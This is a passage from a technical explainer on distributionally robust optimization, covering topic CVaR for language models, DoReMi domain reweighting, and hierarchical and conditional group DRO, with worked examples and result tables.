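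Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it needs one $B_{ij}$ for each pair of examples, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. It also needs a lot of data, because the error that Duchi and colleagues can guarantee shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs. They prove separately that the objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, up to an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ whatever the value of $d$.

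*Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the same paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, tests the method on two real data sets. In the first, a model predicts how similar people find two words. Each pair has 13 human ratings, so the researchers could measure expected losses directly. All the methods had a low average error, but on about the worst 5% of the pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random. Ordinary DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and hiding the labels cut it further.

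On the second data set, COMPAS, the researchers measured the error rate for people with and without each of seven attributes, such as sex or being young, and reported the higher of the two rates. With ERM, that rate was about 38% for six attributes and 44.6% for the seventh, being young. The next table shows how much each method changed these rates.

| Method | Change in error, six attributes | Change in error, youth |
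|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRO, squared version | +8.4 to +10.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Labels hidden, smoothness constant 100 | +7.1 to +10.1 points | +2.7 points |
| Labels hidden, smoothness constant 10 | −0.2 to +1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Labels hidden, smoothness constant 0.001 | −2.6 to −1.1 points | +0.3 points |

Hiding the labels removed the large accuracy losses that ordinary DRO caused on these data, where outcomes are hard to predict. The gains over ERM are less convincing. The smallest constant, which brings the method closest to ERM, gave the best results on six of the attributes. These are also test results for a range of constants, so they do not show which constant someone would have chosen in advance.

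The extension for unrecorded factors, such as income, adds another constant, δ, that limits how much these factors can change the expected loss. At δ = 0 the adversary can use only the inputs, and with no limit it is again as unrestricted as one that can use the labels. In a simulation, setting δ to the true size of the effect gave lower worst-case losses than either extreme.

A user of covariate-only DRO needs to know which inputs are similar enough to share a weight. For photographs or text, this means choosing good features first. Label noise no longer inflates the worst case, but unusual inputs still can, because the adversary may select blurred photographs or garbled records if the model does badly on them.

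### Adversaries with a limited formula

Another way to restrict h is to make the adversary a model with a limited number of parameters. For example, the weight it gives each patient could be proportional to $e^{\varphi \cdot x}$, where x contains the patient's age and blood pressure. Training alternates between changing φ to raise the weighted loss and changing θ to lower it. Such an adversary can emphasise older patients, but it cannot pick out 50 patients with complications unless age or blood pressure sets them apart. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* classes adversarially reweighted learning, which uses a similar adversary, as a form of group DRO.

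The choice of formula partly replaces α. A large neural network could memorise which training examples have high losses, and the result would again resemble CVaR DRO. A simple formula avoids this but protects only the sub-populations it can express. Duchi and colleagues make this objection to methods that draw the weights from a kernel space, a family of functions built by adding up smooth bumps. Those methods give no guarantee for hidden sub-populations, even with unlimited data.

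In their simulations, a kernel adversary degraded least as the number of input dimensions rose from 2 to 50, but it was less accurate than the adversaries with the smoothness limit. With a single input dimension, its excess loss stayed high even in large samples. The true worst case switches abruptly from examples with no weight to examples with full weight, and a sum of smooth bumps approximates such a jump poorly.

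### Selecting whole topics

Hiding labels does not help a language model, because there is no label separate from the text. An ungrammatical sentence is an unusual input, and the adversary may still select it. Oren and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to topics. They compare "sentence CVaR", which is CVaR DRO with sentences as the examples, with "topic CVaR", in which all sentences on a topic share one weight. If $p_z$ is topic z's share of the training data, the adversary chooses new shares $q_z$ that satisfy

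$$q_z \le \frac{p_z}{\alpha}, \qquad \sum_z q_z = 1$$

Topic CVaR is group DRO with a cap on the group weights. In the paper's example of six possible sentences, it gives news and reviews equal weight but does not change how common each sentence is within its topic, so the ungrammatical sentence stays rare.

There is no standard list of topics, so Oren and colleagues infer them with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur together. They set the number of topics to ten and assign each sentence to the best-fitting one. They also replace the loss with an estimate of excess loss, because news is harder to predict than restaurant reviews and would otherwise receive nearly all the weight. They estimate how predictable each topic is by fitting a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their "baselined" loss is the language model's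 loss minus the simple model's average loss on the topic.

Each training round has three steps:

1. Draw a sentence, compute its baselined loss, and update the running average for its topic.
2. Sort the topics by their averages. Starting from the highest, give each one the share $p_z/\alpha$ until the shares add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the sentence, with the step multiplied by $q_z/p_z$.

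Suppose that three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data and have average losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. At α = 0.2, the third topic gets its maximum share of 50% because it has the highest loss. The first topic's maximum is 100%, but it gets only the remaining 50%, which leaves nothing for the second. Sentences on the third topic therefore count 5 times as much as in ERM, and those on the first count 2.5 times as much.

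For the main experiment, Oren and colleagues trained models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews mixed with varying amounts of news, then tested them on reviews alone. The number of review sentences stayed the same, so any deterioration came from the added news. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

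| Training | Perplexity on reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviews only, ordinary training | 32 |
| 10% reviews and 90% news, ordinary training | 43 |
| 10% reviews and 90% news, topic CVaR | about 37.5 |
| Any of the mixtures, sentence-level adversary at α = 0.2 | above 80 |

Topic CVaR reduced perplexity by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by the news text. When the adversary could select individual sentences, the model did far worse than with ordinary training. Oren and colleagues explain that the worst case can then consist entirely of disfluent sentences that match no real test data. This result is the clearest measurement of how much optimising for an implausible worst case can harm a model.

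Other comparisons support this explanation. Without the baseline, the model concentrated on news and did worse on reviews as their share fell. Using the true source of each sentence instead of the inferred topics improved the results only slightly, so the topics captured most of the relevant difference. Topic CVaR also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

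A small amount of news helped ordinary training, whose perplexity on reviews began to rise sharply only when reviews made up less than about 40% of the data. With no news, topic CVaR at α = 0.2 was about 2 points worse than ordinary training. A poor choice of α typically made perplexity 2 or 3 points worse.

Training was unstable at small α, so the researchers never set it below 0.2. They also gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight and gradually reduced the weight of old losses in the running averages. At α = 0.2 the cap guarantees protection only for topics with at least a fifth of the data, so the guarantee does not cover the result for 10% reviews.

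Topic CVaR requires no group labels, but it assumes that future text will be a new mixture of the inferred topics. It can also fit unusual text within a topic poorly. Compared with ordinary training, it gave higher probabilities to typical review sentences about food and service, and lower probabilities to some about accidents and addresses.

### Data sources in language-model training

Large language models learn from a mixture of domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and somebody has to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, make this decision with group DRO, using the domains as groups. They do not keep the model that group DRO trains. Their method has three steps:

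1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each domain is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's, and the algorithm records the domain weights as they change.
3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

The reference model serves the same purpose as Oren and colleagues' simple word model, but it has the same size and design as the proxy, so the two losses are on a similar scale. In a comparison, preferring domains with a high proxy loss alone or a low reference loss alone gave lower accuracy than using the difference between the two losses.

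Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The two small models had 280 million parameters each, and the large one had 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The new mixture raised average accuracy by 6.5 points on five tasks, most of them question answering. The model trained on it took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000. The table shows some of the changes in the mixture.

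| Domain | Default share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |

Perplexity fell in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share of the training data, whereas DRO is usually described as improving the worst case while making the average worse. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, that very unpredictable ones gain little from more, and that what the model learns from the domains in between is useful everywhere. If so, the default mixture was poor, and the experiment shows little about how group DRO trades one group against another.

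The proxy models allow a direct test of group DRO as a training method. The next table compares three models of equal size by log perplexity on each model's worst domain; lower perplexity is better. The number in brackets is how many of the 22 domains the model did better on than a model trained in the ordinary way on the default mixture.

| Training | 280 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
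|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default mixture | 2.39 | 1.94 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 (19) | 2.11 (0) |
| Ordinary, mixture found by group DRO | 2.19 (22) | 1.92 (19) |

At the larger size, group DRO did worse than ordinary training on every domain, including the worst one, which it is meant to improve. Yet the mixture it found still helped an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect that weighting a domain's loss works less well than sampling more examples from it. The result fits Słowik and Bottou's view that ordinary training on another mixture would often give the same solution as robust training, and that the adversary is a way to search for that mixture.

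That search does not always find the same mixture. A 1-billion-parameter proxy gave more weight to a different collection of web text than the smaller proxy did, and its mixture produced a worse 8-billion-parameter model. On a second data set with only eight domains, one round of the method did no better than equal shares. A second round, which used the first round's mixture to train the reference model, did as well as shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

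The method needs only the source of each text, which is usually on record. Its pessimism depends on how finely the user divides the data. Xie and colleagues warn that with very small domains, the adversary could again put all its weight on a few of the worst examples. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) objects that language models are usually trained on each text only once, so the search may have to go through much of the training data before the weights settle, which would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

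Newer work limits how far the domain weights can move. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the weights $q_g$ and equal weights for all m groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \Big\{ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \lambda \sum_g q_g \ln (m q_g) \Big\}$$

The adversary's best weights are then proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. With losses of 1.0 and 0.5 on two groups, the first receives 62% of the weight at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.1. A very small λ gives group DRO, and a very large one gives the plain average of the group losses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tries a similar penalty in continued training of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but describes the experiment as preliminary.

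*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies group DRO to domains when one model learns from several others. The training signal in this setting is noisy, and a few extreme values can determine which domain looks worst, so the method draws on statistical techniques that limit the influence of outliers. In reinforcement learning, the groups can be prompts of similar difficulty, as in the method for mathematics problems described earlier.

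The groups can also be users. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* lists 2024 work by Ramesh and colleagues on preference alignment, in which a language model learns from people's choices between answers. If groups want opposite things, group DRO can keep the model from learning any preference. Suppose that 80% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers, the other 20% always prefer the longer one, and nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking. Ordinary training predicts that the shorter answer will win 80% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO predicts 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. Using excess loss gives the same prediction, because the lowest achievable loss for each group on its own is zero. Group DRO is more useful when the prompts or the users' profiles let one model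 serve both groups well.

### Changes inside a group

All the methods that reweight whole groups assume that new members of a group will resemble the old ones. This is doubtful for a group with 56 photographs. A more general objective lets the adversary change both the groups' shares and the distribution within each group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q:\; d(q,\,p) \le \rho} \; \sum_g q_g \max_{Q_g:\; D(Q_g,\,P_g) \le \varepsilon_g} \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

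Here p contains the groups' shares of the training data, and d and D measure how far the adversary has moved from the training data. The radius ρ limits changes between groups, and $\varepsilon_g$ limits changes within group g. Several earlier objectives are special cases:

| Objective | Shares of the groups | Distribution within a group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | fixed | fixed |
| Group DRO | free | fixed |
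| Topic CVaR | at most 1/α times the original | fixed |
| CVaR DRO | only one group | any weights up to 1/α |
| Hierarchical DRO | free or limited | limited changes |

The adversary can change a group by reweighting its members. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes TopK-Group DRO, which averages only the k highest losses in each group and trains on the group with the largest average. If the ten losses used earlier are split so that 0.1, 1 and 2 are in one group and the other seven are in another, the group DRO objective is 1.03. With k = 2, the group averages are 1.5 and 3.15, so the objective rises to 3.15. The adversary can now give more weight to the example with a loss of 6, even if that example is mislabelled. The method needs group labels and still has much of CVaR DRO's pessimism.

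Jo and colleagues instead let the adversary move examples, using a form of the Wasserstein distance. They measure distance between the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and no example may move further than $\varepsilon_g$ or change its label. Because the distance limit applies to each example separately, they can replace the search over distributions with a search around each example:

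$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \varepsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\Big], \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where z(x) are the features of x and $n_g$ is the size of the group. The second objective can be higher than the first, since some nearby features may not correspond to any possible photograph.

With two labels and a linear last layer, the adversary can lower the margin by $\varepsilon_g \|w\|$. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other, and w is the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. Suppose that ε = 1, ‖w‖ = 5 and an example has a margin of 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The adversary can raise this loss to at most 0.34 in a group of 3,498 photographs and 0.54 in a group of 56.

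This increase in the loss depends on the model, unlike Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups, so training can reduce it by moving the small group's examples further from the decision boundary.

The algorithm adds one step to the online algorithm for group DRO. After drawing an example, it moves the features one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they go beyond $\varepsilon_g$. It then uses the new loss to update the group weights and the model.

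Jo and colleagues tested the method on the usual benchmarks and on versions in which the rarest group changes between training and testing. In the altered CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test. In the altered Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In the altered coloured digits, the rarest group's test images are rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

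| Benchmark | Usual version: group DRO | Usual version: hierarchical | Altered version: group DRO | Altered version: hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The gains are small when the groups stay the same and much larger when they change. On the altered CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.3 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.1. The altered Waterbirds seems easier than the usual version because the original data set labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, the usual version was easier for both methods.

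Adding glasses undid much of group DRO's benefit, so a good worst-group score can be fragile. These results do not establish that the uncertainty set contained the shift, because glasses may move a face's features by more than $\varepsilon_g$. The gain may instead come from the wider margin that the method gives small groups.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, let the adversary move the inputs, with a penalty of γ per unit of distance instead of a fixed limit. They predict income from census data for six groups, defined by race and income level. Each level of education is equally common in the training data, but the test data follow the real distribution. The average in the table weights the six groups equally.

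| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with changes inside groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Knowing the groups improved worst-group accuracy far more than allowing for changes inside them. Allowing for those changes added 5.2 points, less than the new method's standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs. The advantage over group DRO grew to at least 15 points when the researchers varied the levels of education in the test data more widely. However, they plotted each method at its best value of γ, which favours the methods that use γ.

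Hierarchical methods need group labels for training and a distance that reflects how members of a group might really change. They also need a radius or penalty for those changes, and the training data do not determine it. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, limit the groups' shares with a divergence and the changes within each group with a Wasserstein distance, and search automatically for the sizes of these ambiguity sets. The remaining pessimism comes from moving every example in its own worst direction at once, whereas real changes, such as a new camera, tend to affect a whole group in a similar way.

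### When the new inputs are known

Sometimes a user already has inputs from the place where the model will work, but no labels. A hospital may have its own patients' records before it knows their outcomes. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use such records to take away the adversary's choice of inputs. It may choose only how labels depend on inputs, by mixing the patterns found in the labelled sources:

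$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_g(y \mid x)}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where Q is the distribution of the new inputs. This is the reverse of hiding the labels, where the adversary chooses the inputs and the labels follow as usual. A source full of unusual patients no longer makes the objective pessimistic if the new hospital has no such patients.

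The guarantee holds only if the new outcomes follow some mixture of the known patterns. When the sources have nearly the same pattern, or one source receives almost all the weight, the estimated parameters may not be normally distributed even in large samples, so standard confidence intervals can fail. Guo and colleagues repeatedly perturb the adversary's problem to construct intervals that remain valid in these cases.

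The robust model is still pessimistic about the labels. Suppose that two source hospitals have similar patients, but the risk of a complication is 10% in one and 30% in the other. With cross-entropy, the model predicts 30% for the new hospital, because outcomes are harder to predict at 30% than at any lower risk in that range. If the new hospital resembles the safer one, every prediction is three times the true risk.
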